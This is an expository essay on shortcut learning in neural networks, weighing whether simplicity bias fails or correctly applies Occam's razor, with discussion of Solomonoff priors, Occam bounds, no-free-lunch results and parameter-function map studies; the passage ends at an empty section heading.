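# Shortcut learning and the simplicity prior: failure of Occam's razor or its correct application

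## Shortcuts, intended rules and the two readings of the problem

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine-learning model does well on its training data and on fresh data of the same kind, but fails in use because the rule it learned depends on something that merely tended to accompany the right answer. For example, an image classifier finds cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this was enough for a fairly good guess because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

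Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions. Many researchers credit this tendency, called simplicity bias, for the success of networks on new data. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, writes that it embodies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. But "grass means cow" is a simple rule too, so the network's failure to recognize the cow on the beach can be read in two ways. Perhaps the simplicity bias failed. Or perhaps it worked properly and selected the simpler of two rules that fitted the photographs equally well, when people wanted the other rule.

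### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a designer wants a network that sorts pictures into circles and squares. She collects a few thousand pictures, each labeled "circle" or "square", the answer the network should give. By accident, every circle is red and every square is blue.

The network is a long formula that uses a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn the colour values of the pixels into one of the two answers. Training begins with random weights. A program then repeatedly runs pictures through the formula, measures how far the answers are from the labels (this measure is the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The standard procedure of this kind is stochastic gradient descent. The result is a classifier, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as a function from all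 possible inputs to labels. Because the function covers all possible inputs, the finished network will give some answer for a blue circle, although the collection contains no blue circle to settle what that answer should be.

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Colour and shape are both cues here, and each predicts the label perfectly. "Red means circle" and "round means circle" give the same answer on every picture in the collection and differ only on new pictures such as a blue circle or a red square. This is underdetermination, where several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that every finite dataset has any number of classifiers that fit it perfectly but behave differently on other inputs.

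The designer had shape in mind, so "round means circle" is the intended rule. The colour rule is a shortcut: it does well on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails under conditions she cares about. Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on her purpose, not on the pictures. If she had been building a sorter for red and blue parts, and had named the two bins after the shapes that happened to go in them, the pictures and labels would be the same, but colour would be the intended rule and shape the shortcut.

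Something other than the data must then determine which rule the network learns, and this is called inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). It can be a restriction, as when a network receives only the outlines of objects and so cannot represent the colour rule. It can also be a preference, as when a network could represent either rule but training nearly always produces the colour one. A simplicity prior is a preference, because it gives shorter rules more weight before any data come in.

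The designer will normally set aside a random tenth of the pictures before training and test her network on them. These pictures come from the training distribution, meaning the source of the training examples with all its accidental correlations, so every circle among them is red. Statisticians call such test data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Both rules score 100 per cent on it, so she can't tell from the score which one the network has learned. To find out, she needs a distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and those of use, that breaks the link between red and circles. The colour rule may well still work in dimmer lighting, where the circles are still red, but it will fail on blue circles.

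In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) recreate this predicament experimentally for deep neural networks. They arrange all combinations of features such as colour and shape in a grid, train a network only on the diagonal, where each colour occurs with one shape, and then test it on the other cells. With two colours and two shapes, a network that uses only colour gets all four cells right when scored by colour and two of the four when scored by shape.

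*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same design to robot models that receive a camera image and an instruction in words. In training, each task always appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. At test time, the experimenters swap the cues and count how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the instructed one.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to distinguish three claims: that a cue correlates with the label in training, that the learner adopts a rule based on that cue, and that the learner then fails on new data. A network can adopt a rule based on colour without ever failing, provided it never encounters a blue circle.

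### Where the term comes from

The current use of "shortcut learning" dates from the paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which circulated from April 2020 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* later that year. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits them with coining the term. Geirhos and colleagues presented the phenomenon as one already known to machine-learning researchers as dataset bias or covariate shift, and to psychologists through Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. They also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

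The paper centres on a classification of rules by how far they succeed, which Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with a small network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

Most conceivable rules do not fit the training images. "Star, if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. Other rules, such as a list of the training images with their labels, fit those images and no others. This is overfitting, and a test on new images from the training distribution detects it. Some rules pass that test as well, and the paper names several for the stars and moons. One can classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. No test on data from the training distribution can distinguish these rules. A rule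 counts as the intended solution only if it still works as intended after the distribution shifts, and the other rules that pass the first test are shortcuts. Which solution is the intended one is, in the paper's words, "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The network had learned position, and when the researchers put stars and moons in other places, it did no better than random guessing.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest where to look for the reasons the network learned position instead of shape, but they don't offer a full theory. They borrow the "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics, where it covers habits such as shortening "airplane" to "plane", and conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest solution. Which solution is easiest depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimisation procedure. The most common loss for classification encourages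 a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works, and stochastic gradient descent favours simple functions. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the position shortcut that the fully connected network in the toy problem did.

However, the claim that networks learn the easiest rule explains what they learn only if we measure ease separately from the outcome. If the easiest rule is defined as the one that networks learn, the claim is true whatever happens. Ease is also not obviously the same as simplicity. One architecture can learn the position rule easily and another cannot learn it at all, although the sentence describing the rule is the same length in both cases.

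### Ties and conflicts

In the circles and squares example, the shortcut and the intended rule are equally accurate, but in much of what people call shortcut learning they are not. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a case from dermatology. Doctors draw on the skin around lesions they believe to be cancerous, and a network for diagnosing lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. The doctor's judgement may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor for such photographs has to use the ink. The intended rule is less accurate here, and a preference for simplicity is not the reason.

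In underdetermined cases, by contrast, many predictors do equally well on held-out data, and training returns an arbitrary one of them, even though another may be just what the designer wants. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training, can produce networks with different shortcuts. This counts against the view that simplicity always determines which of several equally accurate predictors training returns.

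Not all later definitions follow this distinction. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Some researchers define shortcuts by failure under distribution shift, others by whether the link between cue and label is causal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none during deployment. By that standard, the redness of the circles is not spurious, because shape already determines the label and colour adds no information.

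*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on all the training inputs and has a shorter description. This definition is precise, and it fits the case where the two rules tie on the training data. But it makes shortcuts simpler by definition, so their simplicity can't be an empirical finding. The definition by performance is better suited to asking whether simplicity is to blame, because it leaves open whether shortcuts are simple.

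### The two readings

According to the failure reading, a sound preference for simplicity would have found the general rule from the same pictures, so the network's version of that preference must be defective. *cataloguing priors in theory and practice*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, states the expectation behind this reading, which is that a preference for simple solutions makes a solution more likely to behave similarly in different situations instead of depending on the quirks of a limited training process. On this view, simplicity should have kept the network from learning a rule that fails at the first blue circle.

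*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known statement of the complaint. On data built for the purpose, networks relied only on the simplest feature and ignored more complex features that predicted as well or even better. The paper's everyday example is telling white swans from bears. Colour works for most pictures but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape could classify nearly all the pictures correctly.

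On the correct-application reading, the learner is not at fault. Both rules fit the data, and the network followed Occam's razor by choosing the shorter one. The designer intended it to use shape, but nothing in the data favoured that rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) take this view of networks trained on little data in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They write that falling back on a cruder rule is "not a failure of the learner" when there are too few examples to justify the longer description that a more elaborate rule needs.

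The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, sounds similar but claims less. It says that position and shape are both valid solutions for the stars and moons, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either. The correct-application reading holds that there is a reason, and that the network prefers one rule because it is shorter.

Stated this way, the dispute could easily become one about the word "sound". Sterkenburg and colleagues already suspect that researchers in this field rely on the name "simplicity" where they should have a theorem. But the two readings differ on things an experimenter can observe, and one of them may be right about some networks and data and wrong about others.

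**(a) Which cue wins a tie.** Both readings are consistent with colour winning among the circles and squares. If the correct-application reading is right, the cue with the shorter rule should win for nearly every random seed, whatever the designer intends, with length measured in a way fixed without looking at what networks learn. If the failure reading is right, there should be ties in which the losing rule is as short as the winning rule or shorter, and the network fails to learn it for some other reason, perhaps because colour fills more pixels than an outline does.

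**(b) What happens when counterexamples come in.** Blue circles labelled "circle" are counterexamples, training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong label and the intended rule gives the right one. Once some are added, the colour rule fits the training data only with a list of exceptions. In an invented example, the colour rule takes 10 bits to write down, the shape rule takes 40, and picking out one exception among 4,096 pictures takes 12. With two blue circles, the colour rule and its exceptions take 34 bits, which is still shorter than the shape rule. With three they take 46, so a learner that minimises the total length switches to shape. The correct-application reading predicts such a switch, at a point that can be estimated beforehand from the lengths of the rules and the number of exceptions. On the failure reading, the network stays with colour well past that point and either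 memorises the blue circles one by one or gets them wrong.

**(c) Whether the learner ever prefers a rule that is neither simpler nor more accurate.** A learner that weighs only length against accuracy would never choose such a rule when a better one is within its reach. The correct-application reading therefore rules the case out, and one well-established instance would show that something besides simplicity and fit affects the choice. The failure reading predicts such instances. Weaker evidence can be mistaken for one. The networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a less predictive feature, but the rule they learned was simpler. Whether the simpler rule was worth the lost accuracy depends on how much data they had, because a small loss of accuracy per picture adds up to little over a hundred pictures and a great deal over fifty thousand.

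## What a simplicity prior selects, and what it guarantees

Colour was the correct choice for the circles and squares if an ideal learner that prefers short rules would have chosen it from the same pictures. Ray Solomonoff gave this preference an exact mathematical form in 1964. No network implements it, but it is a standard for judging what networks do.

### From lengths to odds

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with two strings of a million binary digits. A string of a million ones has a very short description. A record of a million coin tosses will probably take about a million bits to describe, because it has no pattern that would make a shorter program possible.

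Lattimore and Hutter measure the complexity of a classification rule by the length of the shortest program that produces the labels when given the inputs. If the label is always the last digit of the input, the list of labels may look random, but "copy the last digit" is a short program. Similarly, a program for the colour rule only has to turn each picture into "circle" or "square", without reproducing the picture. This complexity, K, depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can compute it.

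Solomonoff's prior turns these lengths into probabilities. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular 20-bit program is 2^(−20), about one in a million, and each further bit halves the chance. A rule therefore gets a weight of about 2^(−K). Strictly, the prior adds up the chances of all the minimal programs that give the same output, so an output with many such programs gains weight too (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). Lattimore and Hutter note that the shortest program nearly always dominates this sum, so 2^(−K) is a good approximation.

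Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. The posterior probability of a rule, its probability once the data are in, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability that the rule gives to the observed labels. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out how simple this becomes for a learner that must fit the training data perfectly. The likelihood is 1 for a rule that gets every training label right and 0 for any other rule. For the colour and shape rules, the odds are therefore

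P(colour | data) / P(shape | data) = (1 × 2^(−K_colour)) / (1 × 2^(−K_shape)) = 2^(K_shape − K_colour).

If the shape rule is 10 bits longer than the colour rule, the odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of colour, the same as before the first picture. More red circles and blue squares would eliminate some other rules, but no number of them would change these odds, because both rules give each correct label a probability of 1. A single blue circle labelled "circle" would reduce the colour rule's likelihood to 0, although a longer rule that adds one exception to the colour rule would still fit.

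Suppose only these two rules remain. The ideal learner will then call a new blue circle a square with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. This confidence comes entirely from the prior, because none of the pictures favoured either rule.

Lattimore and Hutter describe a small case in which a learner that always takes the simplest consistent rule gets every test example wrong. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the true label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0, and the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. The prior is the same and the true rule is short in both cases, so Lattimore and Hutter attribute the failure to the training data. They warn that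 the choice of programming language matters a lot for an example this small, and that a realistic version needs more than a thousand inputs. They also prove that with randomly chosen training inputs, the learner's error is at most roughly twice the true rule's complexity divided by the number of labelled examples, as long as those examples are a small part of the whole.

### The Occam bound

The odds are only as good as the prior behind them. But there is also a guarantee for short rules that holds whether or not anyone believes the prior. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth made this kind of result famous in 1987 with a paper called *Occam's Razor*. In one simple version, if a rule of L bits fits all of m independent training examples, then with probability at least 1−δ its error on the training distribution is at most

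(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Here δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample. A rule counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the training distribution. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1−ε, and gets m of them right with probability less than (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). So any particular bad rule is unlikely to fit the data by luck, but there are so many rules that some bad one may well do so. To keep the total risk within δ, we divide it among the rules before seeing the data, giving each rule of L bits the share δ × 2^(−L). In a code where no complete description is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound.

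In an illustrative case with 1,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the colour rule takes 20 bits and the shape rule takes 200. For colour, L ln 2 is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the error is at most 16.9/1,000, or about 1.7 per cent. For shape, the limit is about 14.2 per cent. With 10,000 pictures, the limits fall to 0.17 and 1.4 per cent, but the odds between the rules do not change. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and both rules in fact make no errors on the training distribution. But 1,000 pictures are stronger evidence of this for a rule from a short list of candidates than for one from a long list.

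*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version of the bound for rules that make some training errors. It limits the gap between training error and true error to the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m). This version is looser and would allow the 20-bit colour rule an error of up to 9.2 per cent. Such bounds can still be informative for real networks when the size of the compressed network replaces L. Wilson cites one that, with 95 per cent confidence, limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

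The guarantee covers only the training distribution. A colour rule that gets every blue circle wrong doesn't violate the guarantee, because the source of the training pictures contains no blue circles. If blue circles made up even 1 per cent of the source, only about one in 23,000 samples of a thousand independent pictures would contain none. The bound depends on this kind of reasoning, which works for anything the source produces reasonably often but not for anything it never produces.

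### The case for correct application

The correct-application reading can now be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Both rules fit all the training data. This is true of the circles and squares by construction. It is false of the skin photographs with ink marks, where the ink makes predictions more accurate and so wins partly on the evidence.
2. Data that two rules fit equally well cannot change the odds between them. This follows from Bayes' rule.
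3. A sound learner gives shorter rules more weight before it sees any data. This is Occam's razor itself, and it is the most disputed of the five.
4. The shortcut is the shorter rule. This is plausible for colour, since a program can average a few pixels to find it but has to trace an outline to find the shape. It still depends on the language of description.
5. The network learned the shortcut because it was shorter. Only experiments can establish this. A network that learned colour because colour fills more pixels would reach the same answer as Occam's razor without following it.

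If all five hold, the network made the choice that a sound learner would have made from the same pictures.

Under this argument, we judge a learner by how it used its evidence, not by how well things turned out. Mingard and colleagues list shortcut learning among the problems where a bias towards simplicity can do harm. That is compatible with the argument, because a reasonable inference can still be wrong. But the argument requires that the learner's inference was reasonable, and three objections bear on whether it was.

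### No free lunch

According to a theorem David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-label problems. This is because, of all the possible labellings of the inputs that agree with the training pictures, exactly half label a given blue circle "circle" and the other half label it "square". If all labellings are equally likely, the training pictures contain no information about the blue circle's label, and a preference for short rules does no better than a preference for long ones. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded from them that for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

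Mingard and colleagues trained networks on rules that label strings of seven binary digits, of which there are 128. The networks saw the labels of 64 strings and predicted the rest. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple target rules, a network with a strong simplicity bias did much better than one with a weaker bias. On very complex targets, both did badly. Nearly all possible targets are complex, so the advantage on simple ones barely changes the average over all targets.

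The usual reply is that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter observe that if they were, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption absurd for any real situation. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if problems are instead distributed according to Solomonoff's prior, some learner beats chance, but they call this result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny.

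Compression experiments also give direct evidence that real data have structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, start from the fact that almost no random string is compressible, since at most one in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting both the bits needed to encode the network as compactly as possible and those needed to correct its predictions. For most of the datasets, the total was far smaller than for a plain list of the labels, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. Even networks designed for images gave useful error bounds on tabular data, such as airline delays, that have no spatial structure. Wilson concludes that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low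 complexity, and that this is why one type of network can succeed at so many different tasks.

This reply is a convincing defence of short rules against lookup tables and random guesses. It gives much less support for preferring colour to shape, because a world in which labels follow colour is just as structured as one in which they follow shape, and both rules compress the labels extremely well. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems from a model's failure on examples from outside its training distribution. Justifying odds of 1,024 to 1 between two short rules would require evidence that the shorter one is usually right when the two predict different labels, which the compressibility of real datasets does not provide.

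### Do the guarantees presuppose the razor?

Simplicity probably has little to do with the Occam bound's guarantee, even though the bound seems to justify a preference for simple rules without any assumption about the world. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 remark about such results, that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". The guarantee depends on how many rules are on the list, so a list of equally many arbitrary rules would have given the same guarantee. Daniel Herrmann illustrated this in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of complex rules and comes with a parallel guarantee.

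The proof of the bound divides the risk δ among the rules in advance, and any division works. In the example of the circles and squares, suppose the designer gives the shape rule a 20-bit code and the colour rule a 200-bit code before she collects any pictures. The two error bounds then swap, to 1.7 per cent for shape and 14.2 per cent for colour. Both calculations are valid, and the bound is lower for whichever rule she gave the shorter code before seeing the data, whatever her reason for choosing it.

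Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes a similar case against Solomonoff's guarantee, as he first did in 2016. Solomonoff's method eventually makes the right predictions for every sequence that a computer program could generate, because it gives every such hypothesis some positive weight. In the basic version of the result, the total extra loss compared with any one hypothesis is at most the negative logarithm of its starting weight, however the weights were chosen. The weights have to shrink eventually, since they can't add up to more than 1, but they need not shrink in order of simplicity. Sterkenburg adds that no learner a computer can run has the universal guarantee. For any such learner, one can construct a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next digit to which the learner gives a probability of at most one half. Every real learner therefore relies on restrictive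 assumptions, which suit some data and not others.

Neth also argues that the two standard defences of Solomonoff's prior do not work together. The first responds to the objection that different programming languages make different rules short. In Nelson Goodman's example, "all emeralds are green" competes with "all emeralds are grue", where grue things are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Both rules fit every emerald observed so far, and a language with a basic word for "grue" can make the second one shorter. Defenders reply that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. The second defence is that computers can approximate the prior even though they cannot calculate it. According to Neth, however, the computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders must then accept either that the choice of language may always matter or that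 no actual learner can use the prior.

Even if two priors come to agree that the next picture will be a red circle or a blue square, they can still disagree about how to label a blue circle if the data never include one.

Sterkenburg defends one version of the razor in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. He argues that it is better to start from a simple class of rules, because a learner that picks the best-fitting rule from such a class has a stronger guarantee of coming close to the best rule in it. He measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, which doesn't depend on how the rules are written down. But the guarantee only compares the learner's rule with the best one in the class, so the class has to be chosen using what one already knows about the problem. The argument also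 gives no reason to prefer the simpler of two individual rules. A designer who knows that colour is irrelevant could even use the argument to favour shape. She could leave out the colour rules, perhaps by giving the network only outlines, and the class would be smaller. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more sceptical of appeals to simplicity, and objects that "simplicity" remains vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure.

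These criticisms weaken the claim that the network applied Occam's razor correctly. The colour rule is the correct choice under a prior that weights rules by length, but no theorem shows that this prior is right for the designer's pictures. The criticisms weaken the failure reading just as much, because anyone who thinks a sound prior would have selected the shape rule needs a reason to give shape more weight, and the guarantees do not provide one. The designer has a reason, since she knows what she wants the sorter for, but she did not give the network that knowledge.

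### True explanations and good predictions

In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, the philosopher Kevin Kelly objects to the goal of these arguments. Kelly argues that the razor is meant to pick out the true theory from its rivals. Bounds on error concern only what he calls passive prediction, in which the same kind of data keeps coming whatever anyone does with the predictions. But people act on their beliefs, and this can change the data. A factory that trusts the designer's sorter might start painting its circles blue to save money, and a rule that had predicted perfectly would stop working. Sterkenburg accepts the point and connects it with distribution shift, but he sees it as a limit on what statistical learning theory covers, not a mistake in the theory.

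Kelly's view has a precedent in Isaac Newton's first rule of reasoning, which Mingard and colleagues quote in their account of the razor's origins. Under that rule, scientists should admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the phenomena. Advocates of Solomonoff's approach tend to see no conflict between finding true causes and predicting correctly. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes science as the application of Ockham's razor, on the grounds that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions. But the two goals diverge in the circles and squares example, where the colour rule predicts every label in the training distribution even though colour is not why the designer gave the pictures those labels.

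Using Occam's razor to look for the true explanation would not necessarily have selected shape. "She labelled them by colour" explains the training labels as well as "she labelled them by shape", and it would have been true if the designer had been sorting red parts from blue ones. Given only the pictures and labels, a search for the simplest explanation faces the same tie as a search for the simplest predictor.

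Kelly's own defence of the razor does not avoid this either. He argues that always choosing the simplest theory compatible with the evidence makes inquiry more efficient over its whole course, as new evidence keeps arriving and the inquirer can change her mind. If colour is the simpler theory, his advice is to believe it until a blue circle labelled "circle" turns up, and then to give it up. If training ends before such a circle appears, the network has no chance to make that correction.

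## Which cue a network picks when several predict the label equally well

The designer of the circle sorter chooses the number of layers, their sizes and the training procedure, none of which specifies a preference for rules with short descriptions. If the network favours colour because the colour rule is short, that preference must have another source. One proposal is that it exists before training starts, because most settings of the weights produce simple functions.

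### Weights drawn at random

A network of one artificial neuron shows how this can happen. The neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and answers 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The two inputs can occur in four combinations, so there are sixteen possible rules for labelling them. Suppose the weights and the third number are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. About 27.7 per cent of draws give the rule "always 1", and another 27.7 per cent give "always 0". Only about 1.5 per cent give the rule "1 only if both inputs are 1". For "always 1", the third number has to be positive and the weights must not be negative enough to outweigh it, and many draws meet these conditions. For the "both" rule, the third number has to be negative, larger in size than either weight, and smaller in size than the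 sum of the two weights.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the same effect in larger networks. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. The share of random settings that produce a given function f, written P(f), serves as the network's prior.

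Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network could express almost all of them. Some functions came up repeatedly in random draws, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. If the law holds for all the functions, the most common one accounts for about 1.1 per cent of draws, and the frequencies span about 39 orders of magnitude.

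Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the frequent functions were simple by writing each one as a string of its 128 answers and calculating the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that is low when a string repeats its own patterns. All the frequent functions had low complexity. A function's frequency also correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression. The group used a complexity measure suited to images and found a similar correlation in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

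### Why a frequent function has a short description

The theory behind these experiments gives an upper limit on how common a function can be:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived the limit in 2018 for a wide range of systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as RNA folding.

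A short program can specify the network's architecture and, in principle, run through all the weight settings, count how often each function appears, and assign the shortest codewords to the most frequent functions. A function that a fraction P(f) of the settings produce gets a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. If one setting in a thousand produces a function, its description takes about ten bits plus the fixed length of the program. So K(f) is at most log2(1/P(f)) plus a constant, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). The factor a appears when a practical estimate, such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, replaces the true K.

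The limit prevents complex functions from being common but does not require simple ones to be, so even an unbiased network, which gave every function the same share of settings, would satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that the argument does not prove that a network is biased, only that any bias will follow this pattern. The evidence that networks are biased comes from the sampling.

In a sense, every prior is also a simplicity prior. Sterkenburg notes that probability distributions correspond to description lengths, with high probabilities matching short descriptions. One could therefore always invent a code that gives short descriptions to the functions a network is most likely to compute. The sampling results are not trivial in this way because they measure simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity and logical expressions, which existed before anyone looked at what these networks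 compute.

Suppose the colour and shape rules for the circles and squares both lie close to the limit. The constant b then cancels, and the prior odds in favour of colour are about 2^(a(K_shape − K_colour)). If a equals 1, these are the odds under Solomonoff's prior. The odds are less extreme when a is smaller.

### Weakening the bias

A correlation between frequency and simplicity does not show that the prior is the reason trained networks generalise. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Mingard and colleagues tested whether it is by varying the strength of the bias. They again used functions of seven binary inputs, now with a ten-layer network. Each neuron passed its total through an activation function, in this case a smooth curve called tanh. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve and varied its spread from 1 to 8. With a wide spread, such a network enters a chaotic regime,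 in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions weakens. With ReLU, another common activation function, the spread made hardly any difference.

Even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Random weights still nearly always produced a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the chance of drawing some function of complexity K is proportional to 2^K × 2^(−αK). At α = 1 the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is nearly what Mingard and colleagues found at a spread of 1. At α = 0.8, a factor of 2^(0.2K) remains, so a complexity of 100 bits would be about a million times as likely as a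 complexity near zero.

The experimenters then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings, with a thousand random starts for each target function, until the networks got every training label right. The strong bias greatly reduced errors on simple targets but helped little on very complex ones. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased network usually learned one more complex.

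The strongly biased network and the colour rule failed in similar ways. Both fitted all the training examples, were simpler than the true rule, and were wrong on other inputs. An ordinary test could detect the network's error because the 64 test strings came from the same source as the training strings, but a test on more red circles and blue squares would not detect the colour rule's error.

The spread of the initial weights affects the prior, but it also changes where training starts and how corrections pass through the layers. The prior still probably caused most of the difference between the two networks, because Mingard and colleagues could predict most of the outcome without training anything. For each level of complexity K, they multiplied P(K), the probability of drawing a function of that complexity, by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function that mislabels a share ε of all inputs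 fits all m training examples. They averaged this over the five most accurate functions at each level. The results matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, for three target functions and several sizes of training set.

It is less certain that the finding applies to larger networks. In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the paper, one referee called the seven-input set-up "extremely unrealistic" and never accepted it. The authors replied that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results, and that their network could express all 2^128 functions and could easily be made to overfit, which is the puzzle they wanted to explain. They also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and a wider spread increased the errors there too. These checks support the claim that a bias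 towards simple functions helps larger networks generalise, but they don't show how likely a network is to pick one particular cue over another in a photograph.

### From random weights to trained ones

In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Mingard and three co-authors examined whether this matters in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For several standard networks and datasets, they estimated how often stochastic gradient descent ends at each function that fits the training data, and compared this with how often random weights that fit the data produce the same function. The two probabilities correlated closely. The paper concludes that gradient descent behaves, to a first approximation, as if it sampled from the prior, and that it is not the main source of inductive bias.

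Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the gap in test accuracy between networks trained by gradient descent and a typical setting of the weights that fits the training data depends on how much data there is. They studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of a typical setting. With 30 MNIST training digits, a typical setting of their base network classified 28.5 per cent of the test digits correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7 per cent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap also narrowed in most of their other comparisons. This helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since one had used at most 32 training examples and another had used far more.

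With little data, training finds weights that generalise much better than typical weights that fit the training data, so the prior is only part of the explanation in that case. When two cues predict the label equally well, a modest contribution from the training procedure may well determine which one the network uses if the prior odds are close, but it will not change the outcome if the prior favours colour by a huge factor.

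Training can also add a preference for simplicity by penalising large weights, as many procedures do. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), minimising the overall size of the weights acts as a very strong prior for functions that short programs can compute.

### Four cues and one label

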